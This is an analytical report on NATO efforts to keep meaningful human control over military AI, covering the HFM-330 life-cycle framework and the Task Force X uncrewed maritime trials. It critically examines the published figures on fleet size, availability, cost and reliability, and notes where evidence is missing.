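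*Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, describes how people defer to a system that seems reliable. An operator who has seen the robot identify 50 fighters correctly may barely look at the next picture, even with a full minute to check it. Experts in the Asser Institute's *Decision Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* discussed how software that only advises people can also erode their control. A headquarters that adopts the teaming study's ideas would therefore face this risk.

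### The STO's answer

The STO held an earlier workshop on meaningful human control, HFM-322, which reported in June 2023. Its co-chair was Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO, a Dutch research organisation. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) argues that designers should treat control as a core objective, and that several people can share it and exercise it both before and during a machine's use.

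HFM-330 did similar work for four years, with members from countries including the United States, Britain, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Australia. NATO STO published the final report in December 2025 and publicised it on 14 January 2026. The group classifies control by whether it is exercised in advance or in real time, by one person or several, and directly or indirectly. An operator who stops the tunnel robot by radio has direct control in real time. An engineer who earlier limited how far it can travel has contributed to control in advance.

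The case for control in advance is partly practical, since people who cannot intervene during a mission can only influence it beforehand. Boardman and McNeish point out that real-time supervision may be impossible if an enemy jams the radio, the machine has to react too quickly, there are too many machines, or the information is too complex for a person to process. They also cite research that finds supervision a poor fit for newer kinds of AI, such as the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

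HFM-330 accordingly divides the life of a system into six stages. In the case of the tunnel robot, they might involve the following:

1. **Law, policy and culture.** Politicians and commanders decide whether the robot may ever fire without approval, and in what circumstances.
2. **Design.** Engineers divide the tasks between robot and operator, study what the operator needs to see, and treat a loss of human control as a risk in its own right.
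3. **Testing.** Testers check the robot and also whether its operators can control it, in dust and darkness and alongside the other equipment that the unit uses.
4. **Training and mission planning.** Soldiers learn the robot's weaknesses and rehearse. The commander studies the particular tunnel and the law that applies there.
5. **Mission.** The operator watches and intervenes, or relies on preset limits on the robot's time, area and behaviour where the signal fails.
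6. **Debrief.** The unit reviews what the robot did and how people used it, and reports any loss of control.

After the debrief, everyone may have to return to an earlier stage. If soldiers report that the robot mistook crutches for rifles, the engineers may retrain it, but the testers must then retest it.

The group also places the methods of control in what it calls a holistic bowtie model. According to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the model connects human-machine systems with organisations and societies, and those with larger systems such as Earth and space. Several members of the group, including Flemisch and Baltzer, also set out the model in a book chapter, *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* says that the group's report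 offers 17 possible methods, ranging from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and training for organisations, and that the group says no universal solution exists.

The model's breadth is somewhat useful because mapping the different levels helps people notice their options and see that one may weaken another. If the operator cannot recognise a crutch, for example, the engineers could fit a better camera, the unit could train her to wait, or the ministry could forbid firing in tunnels with civilians inside. But a better camera might encourage the ministry to relax its rule. The planetary level is less obviously helpful to someone who has to buy or command a robot. Researchers outside NATO have also adopted a life-cycle approach. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the Center for War Studies at a Danish university, covers nine stages.

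This is a reasonable answer to nominal control, because its causes often arise well before the mission. An operator at the tunnel entrance cannot add a missing stop function or give herself more time. Boardman and McNeish cite the philosopher Steven Umbrello, who thinks control over design is more stringent than having a person on the loop, since that person may not understand why the machine behaves as it does.

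But control in advance works only for situations that somebody anticipated. Boardman and McNeish accept that planners would have to account for possible moral, ethical and legal contingencies. If nobody expected a family to be hiding behind a barricade, and the radio fails, the operator's preparation will help only if the preset limits happen to stop the robot. Amoroso and Tamburrini's objection rests on this kind of case, and spreading control over more stages does not remove it. A cautious commander could keep the robot from firing whenever it loses contact, but this would reduce its military value.

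Spreading control can also spread responsibility too thinly. INSS lists this among the risks once machines select and carry out actions within set missions. After a wrongful killing, the operator could blame the training, the trainers could blame the design, and the designers could blame the ministry's requirements. Boardman and McNeish's examples of oversight include a record of who is responsible for an AI system's effects. Such a record would help, provided the people named in it had enough power to prevent the harm.

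### Measuring whether control is real

HFM-330 drafted sample requirements for each of the six dimensions, so that buyers could write them into contracts and test the finished product against them. One requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict the machine's behaviour, decide and act. The square brackets mark a value that each project must set. Other requirements leave open how much functionality a person needs and how accurate their predictions must be.

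The blanks are understandable, since a missile defence system and a tunnel robot need different numbers, but choosing those numbers is the hardest part. A manufacturer could fill in two seconds and pass its own test. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025) acknowledges that it remains unclear how to turn meaningful human control into verifiable requirements. The STO symposium where Boardman and McNeish presented their paper reached a similar view, and NATO STO's summary calls for "robust evaluation metrics".

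Boardman and McNeish expect the acceptance tests to put users in live or simulated conditions, but they report no results from such tests. For example, a test could have operators supervise the robot through 200 simulated missions, in 20 of which it proposes a wrong target. Operators might stop 18 of these mistakes when they have 20 seconds to decide, but only 6 when they have five seconds. The human check would then reduce wrongful attacks by a factor of ten in the slower condition and by a factor of only about 1.4 in the faster one. The researchers would also need to count how often operators stopped correct attacks, because an operator who rejected every target would also prevent all wrongful attacks.

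These figures are invented, but real ones would give a buyer grounds to reject the five-second design. They would not settle how many wrongful attacks are acceptable, which is a legal and political decision. Without such tests, the six dimensions and the life cycle remain plausible expert judgement. Each dimension describes something an operator obviously needs, but no reported measurement shows that a system designed this way leaves people with more control. The teaming study's warnings about lost skills are somewhat better supported, because they draw on aviation, where crews have worked with automation for decades. Its proposals for fluid authority and mutual learning in headquarters still need a trial against an ordinary staff.

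JAPCC's July 2026 roadmap on uncrewed aircraft that team with crews suggests where tests would be useful. The centre intends the roadmap to inform the allies, not direct them. A pilot who directs several such aircraft while flying her own, perhaps under fire, has little attention to spare. Simulator experiments could help establish how many aircraft she can direct before she starts giving approval without properly considering it.

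Even a good result in the simulator may not last. Boardman and McNeish note that control has to adapt as the surroundings, the chain of command and the AI itself change, and that reassessing it quickly during an operation will be difficult. They also warn that people can control each system and still lose control of the whole. For example, the watch officer with ten patrol boats might be able to stop or redirect any of them, but find that all ten have followed the same suspicious trawler and left the cables unguarded.

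## Trials of uncrewed systems at sea

ACT began Task Force X in January 2025, after more than two years of incidents involving pipelines and cables in the Baltic Sea. That month NATO also started Baltic Sentry, a patrol operation built around crewed warships, and ACT wanted uncrewed vessels to support it. ACT's *Task Force X Baltic and the Future of NATO Maritime Vigilance* (2025) dates the launch to late 2024. Planning had begun by then, since Admiral Vandier was describing a fleet of surveillance drones in early December (Gosselin-Malo, *NATO trials naval drones in Baltic Sea demo*, 2025).

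A ship can cut an undersea cable by dragging its anchor along the seabed. UK Defence Journal reported in February 2026 that Vandier accepts NATO can't physically prevent this. He wants sensors to detect the sound of the anchor and patrols to identify the ship, which he compares to catching robbers on video. Such surveillance would deter only captains who expect to be punished, and a cut cable would still need repair. A Finnish official quoted in ACT's *Task Force X Baltic* (2025) put the cost of one incident involving the Estlink power cable at 200 million euros.

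The second reason was a shortage of ships. Vandier says a frigate costs 5 million a day at sea, though he doesn't give the currency. ACT wanted uncrewed boats to take over routine surveillance and free crewed ships for urgent tasks. It also wanted to cover gaps in the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their identity and position.

### The June 2025 trial

The main Baltic trial ran from 9 to 27 June at sites from the Netherlands to Finland, after a four-day trial off Denmark in February. ACT hired more than 40 of the uncrewed vehicles and NATO's Allied Maritime Command deployed them, according to Naval News' *NATO’s Task Force X Baltic Demonstrates Multi-Domain Response* (2025). The STO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) led the underwater work from its research ship. CMRE's *Maritime Unmanned Systems Enablers* reports that ACT also funds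 some of the centre's research on uncrewed vessels.

Most of the vehicles were boats, but there were also small aircraft and underwater gliders, one type of which carried an acoustic sensor. One aircraft was tethered to a boat by a cable that carried its data and supplied power, so it could stay up almost indefinitely. A higher camera sees farther because the horizon is more distant. At 3 metres above the water it can see about 6 kilometres, and at 50 metres about 25.

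The vehicles patrolled, watched narrow straits, inspected the areas around cables and sometimes intercepted ships. Saildrone's *Unmanned, Unmatched* describes how four of the company's slow surveillance boats reported ships of interest to NATO operators, and fast uncrewed boats then went to investigate. Saildrone is enthusiastic about the result, but it has a commercial interest because it sells this data as a service.

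Much of the work was combining the data into one picture. The boats came from many manufacturers, so they used a NATO standard, STANAG 4817, that gives different command systems a common language. A network using this standard maintained a map of the vehicles and their detections, and another program merged and analysed the data. The Finnish Navy added its own round-the-clock picture of the Gulf of Finland. NATO commands received the combined picture, and the organisers streamed it to the allied leaders' summit in The Hague. Rear Admiral Søren Kjeldsen of the Danish Navy, which hosted 16 vehicles from six companies, said the merging had succeeded.

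In Finland, the companies operated their own 13 surface boats and 5 underwater vehicles, while ACT supplied the data environment and the standards. A Finnish officer quoted in ACT's *Uncrewed Systems Trialed in Finnish Waters under Task Force X Baltic Initiative* (2025) said this arrangement set the trial apart from a normal exercise with allied soldiers and equipment. The Finnish part therefore mostly tested whether the manufacturers' experts could run the vehicles, and a navy would have to test separately whether its own sailors could.

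### The headline figures

ACT's fact sheet *Task Force X-Baltic* reports that more than 70 systems took part over three weeks, achieved "an average of 75% availability for eight hours per day", and cost a third as much as comparable coverage with crewed frigates.

ACT had earlier reported "over 60" systems, but that was on 18 June, halfway through the trial, and more vehicles may have arrived later. Vandier has since spoken of 50 boats plus 20 from the United States, which makes 70, but the earlier count already included American vehicles. NATO also counts 70 air and sea drones from March to October 2025. The counts probably differ because they cover different dates and types of vehicle, but ACT has not published a list that would settle the question.

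The availability figure also needs interpretation. Suppose that there were exactly 70 systems, and that on an average day 75% of them were ready for eight hours each:

70 × 0.75 × 8 = 420 system-hours per day

The total is also 420 system-hours a day if all 70 systems were ready for 75% of an eight-hour day. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is an average of 17.5 available systems at any moment, across a trial area that stretched from the Dutch coast to the Gulf of Finland. If all the systems worked the same eight-hour shift, about 52 were ready during the shift and none for the other 16 hours. "Available" may also mean ready at the pier, in which case the systems spent less time watching the sea.

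This average is respectable for a first trial of hired equipment, but well short of the "persistent" surveillance that ACT says the systems provided. It combines long-endurance boats with small aircraft, so a buyer can't tell from it which models were dependable.

The cost figure is harder to check because ACT does not publish the calculation. It is unclear whether it includes the companies' operators, the staff ashore, the data links and lost boats. Kuptel and Williams warned in 2014 that uncrewed systems often need unforeseen extra staff. The comparison is also with a frigate, an expensive ship that can board suspicious vessels, hunt submarines and shoot down aircraft. Photographing a tanker requires none of these abilities, so a coastguard cutter or a shore radar might have been a fairer comparison. One third is plausible, but a finance ministry should ask to see the calculation.

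ACT also reports that the fleet tracked hundreds of vessels a day, including Russian military ships and the "shadow fleet". But the Baltic was already well watched. A Finnish interior ministry adviser said at the time that little happened there without Finland or its allies knowing. ACT has not released the number of ships the drones found that existing radars, patrols and satellites had missed, which would show more clearly what the drones added.

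### What people did and what the machines did

ACT's public accounts of the trial do not give the number of operators per vessel, the number of times people intervened, or the number of false alarms. They also give very little detail on which functions ran without a person. The Finnish account mentions "autonomous tracking", which could mean that a boat kept its camera on a ship after an operator selected it, or that the boat also selected the ship itself.

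It is hard to learn much about human-machine teaming without knowing how many boats each person controlled, since the map in The Hague could have looked the same with one boat per person or ten. Giving each boat its own remote pilot does not reduce the number of sailors needed, though it keeps them out of danger. Having one person supervise ten boats requires fewer people but increases the risk that human control is only nominal.

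False alarms also affect the cost. If the fleet tracked 500 innocent ships a day and its software wrongly flagged 2% of them, there would be ten false alerts a day. If a crewed ship had to investigate each one, that work would occupy the frigates that the drones were supposed to free. Missed detections matter at least as much. ACT could measure them by having a friendly ship drag an anchor without telling the operators when, but it has not reported such a test.

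The trial showed that equipment from many companies could feed a shared picture within weeks, which NATO could not have assumed beforehand. The public evidence on human-machine teaming shows only that machines gathered data and people received it.

### From ACT's fleet to national fleets

On 12 February 2026, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden signed a letter of intent to acquire uncrewed systems for use at sea together, by developing, buying or leasing them. The letter opens a second phase, in which countries own the boats and NATO can assign tasks to the boats. It covers "naval engagements" as well as surveillance.

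ACT no longer leads the demonstrations in the Baltic. It now calls itself a facilitator and integrator, meaning it connects the national projects, supports a shared data environment and tries to keep the systems compatible. ACT's *Task Force X Baltic Phase II* (2025) announced regional operations centres in Denmark and Sweden by mid-2026, and a possible shared contract through NATO's procurement agency. ACT's *From Demonstration to Adoption* (2026) reported that in May 2026 work on easier purchasing was still under way, and that the shared surveillance network was due later that year.

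Purchases so far are modest. Britain and the United States, which did not sign the letter, have awarded contracts to companies that took part in the trial, though ACT does not claim that the trial led to the contracts. Germany has bought uncrewed vessels for reconnaissance, underwater sensing and mine clearance. It is the only one of the letter's eight signatories for which ACT's fact sheet lists a purchase, although Sweden has its own Task Force X programme, Latvia has a centre for autonomous systems and Denmark has continued its trials.

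Vandier leaves the size of the fleet to the countries, but he suggested that 20 boats for each Baltic country, under 100 in total, would be enough to monitor the sea. Twenty for each of the eight signatories would be 160, so he may have had fewer countries in mind. At the availability reported in June 2025, about 25 of 100 boats would be on watch at any moment.

ACT has meanwhile carried the model to other seas:

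| Project | Leadership | Purpose and progress |
|---|---|---|
| North Sea | Linked to Dutch trials | Protecting undersea infrastructure, and countering misuse of uncrewed systems |
| Arctic | ACT, with CMRE as technical lead | Surveillance over long distances with poor communications; first tests off Iceland in June and July 2026, final demonstration due in summer 2027 |
| Central Mediterranean | Italy | More than 100 systems at sea, in the air and on land, from 22 June to 10 July 2026 |

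The Mediterranean project was the first led by a single country instead of ACT (D'Urso, 2026, *Italy Leads NATO's First Fully Multi-Domain Task Force X*). The other contributors were Croatia, Latvia, Slovenia and the United States (ACT, 2026, *NATO and Italy Launch Task Force X-Central Mediterranean*).

The Arctic project planned another trial in Norway for late November and early December 2026, with 12 companies. Its representatives told Future Warfare Magazine, in *NATO’s Task Force X-Arctic delineates upcoming tests & demonstrations* (2026), that they want systems from different countries to work together and make decisions automatically, which would free commanders for more pressing problems. They did not say which decisions. The first experiments let companies demonstrate their products, and military operators are to join as the technology matures. By early December 2026, none of the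 three projects had published figures on availability or cost like those from the Baltic.

### REPMUS and the use of force

The Baltic fleet was small compared with the one at REPMUS, an exercise with uncrewed vessels that Portugal hosts every year. The 2026 edition ran from 31 August to 25 September and involved 300 uncrewed systems, more than 3,700 participants, 60 companies and representatives of 36 navies, according to NATO (2026).

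ACT probably played a limited part in REPMUS 26. Baird Maritime's *NATO completes unmanned systems exercise in Portugal* reports that ACT and Allied Maritime Command co-organised the 2025 edition, which NATO combined with an exercise of its own. For 2026, Vavasseur (2026), in *US and German Navies Conduct Minelaying Operations at REPMUS 26*, lists the organisers as the Portuguese Navy, NATO, the University of Porto and the European Defence Agency, but does not specify which part of NATO. ACT's only documented link to the 2026 edition is that Task Force X-Arctic took part. The 300 systems therefore reflect allied interest and can't be counted as ACT's own fleet.

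REPMUS also came closer to combat. More than 60 uncrewed boats and aircraft staged a mock attack on a Portuguese frigate, which had up to 30 uncrewed escorts. The attackers' aircraft found the frigate and guided the boats towards it. Nine command systems shared a single picture of the situation, using the same standard as ACT's Baltic trial. Warsight's *REPMUS 26* (2026) reports that the organisers did not discuss the outcome at the time. The published account does not explain who approved the simulated attacks or how.

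ACT's own trials closest to this subject were on land. Over two weeks in Latvia in October 2026, it tested linked digital networks, targeting and defence against drones. The general in charge of ACT's capability development said that the targeting part would give commanders "timely, trusted, and traceable options" (Cazalet, 2026, *Destroying 9 million drones a year*). This leaves the choice with the commander, at least in principle, but he didn't say how long commanders have to decide or how often they reject an option.

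The surveillance results from the Baltic cannot fill this gap. An operator on a surveillance patrol who misidentifies a trawler wastes a trip and can look again. An operator controlling a weapon may have only seconds to decide and no chance to check, and the allies have different rules about what she must approve. Vandier has said some of the systems tested in the Baltic "can be weaponised". A navy that arms one would need new tests of the machine and of the people in charge of it.

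### Speed and testing

In Defense One's *NATO innovation chief*, Vandier argues that faster adoption would help deter Russia. He says Russia is constantly adapting its drones, satellite imagery and command systems, and may make a "miscalculation" like its 2022 invasion of Ukraine if it thinks NATO is falling behind. Ordinary military purchases take 5 to 15 years by ACT's estimate, while adversaries change their software in weeks. Vandier considers it a great mistake to buy an uncrewed vessel and expect to keep it for ten years.

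Field trials are a form of testing, and Allied Command Transformation argues that they expose practical problems earlier, because equipment that works in a controlled demonstration may struggle at sea or on a network under attack. Slow purchasing also has drawbacks, since a navy that spends eight years writing requirements can easily end up with an obsolete boat.

Short trials are bad at finding rare failures. At 420 system-hours a day, the 19 days in June come to about 8,000 system-hours. Even if nothing serious went wrong in that time, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true rate of serious failures at 3 in 8,000 hours, or about one every 2,700 hours. A fleet of 100 boats working at the same rate would log 600 hours a day and could therefore have a serious failure every four or five days. The evidence is weaker still because the hours were divided among many different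 models, and a trial in June could not test them in ice or during long winter nights.

Vandier expects navies to replace sensors, weapons and command software every one or two years. Under NATO's reliability principle, each replacement requires more testing, which has to be funded. ACT has also written that it worked directly with companies "to bypass bureaucratic delays", but it does not specify which delays. Few people would object if they were purchasing paperwork, but people under time pressure can also see safety checks and legal reviews of weapons as bureaucracy.

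There is little public evidence that ACT applied the Principles of Responsible Use in these projects. Its main accounts of Task Force X do not mention them. ACT promises "human oversight in critical operations" in the Baltic and "ultimate human control" in the Mediterranean. Both phrases resemble the principle of governability, but ACT defines neither. ACT may have made internal assessments, which its press office would have little reason to publicize.

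An assessment of the June trial would have needed to cover accountability, because ACT hired many of the boats, Allied Maritime Command deployed them, and company staff operated them in Finland. If one of those boats had hit a yacht, the principle of responsibility would have required it to be clear who was accountable. The contracts presumably specify this, but ACT has not published them.
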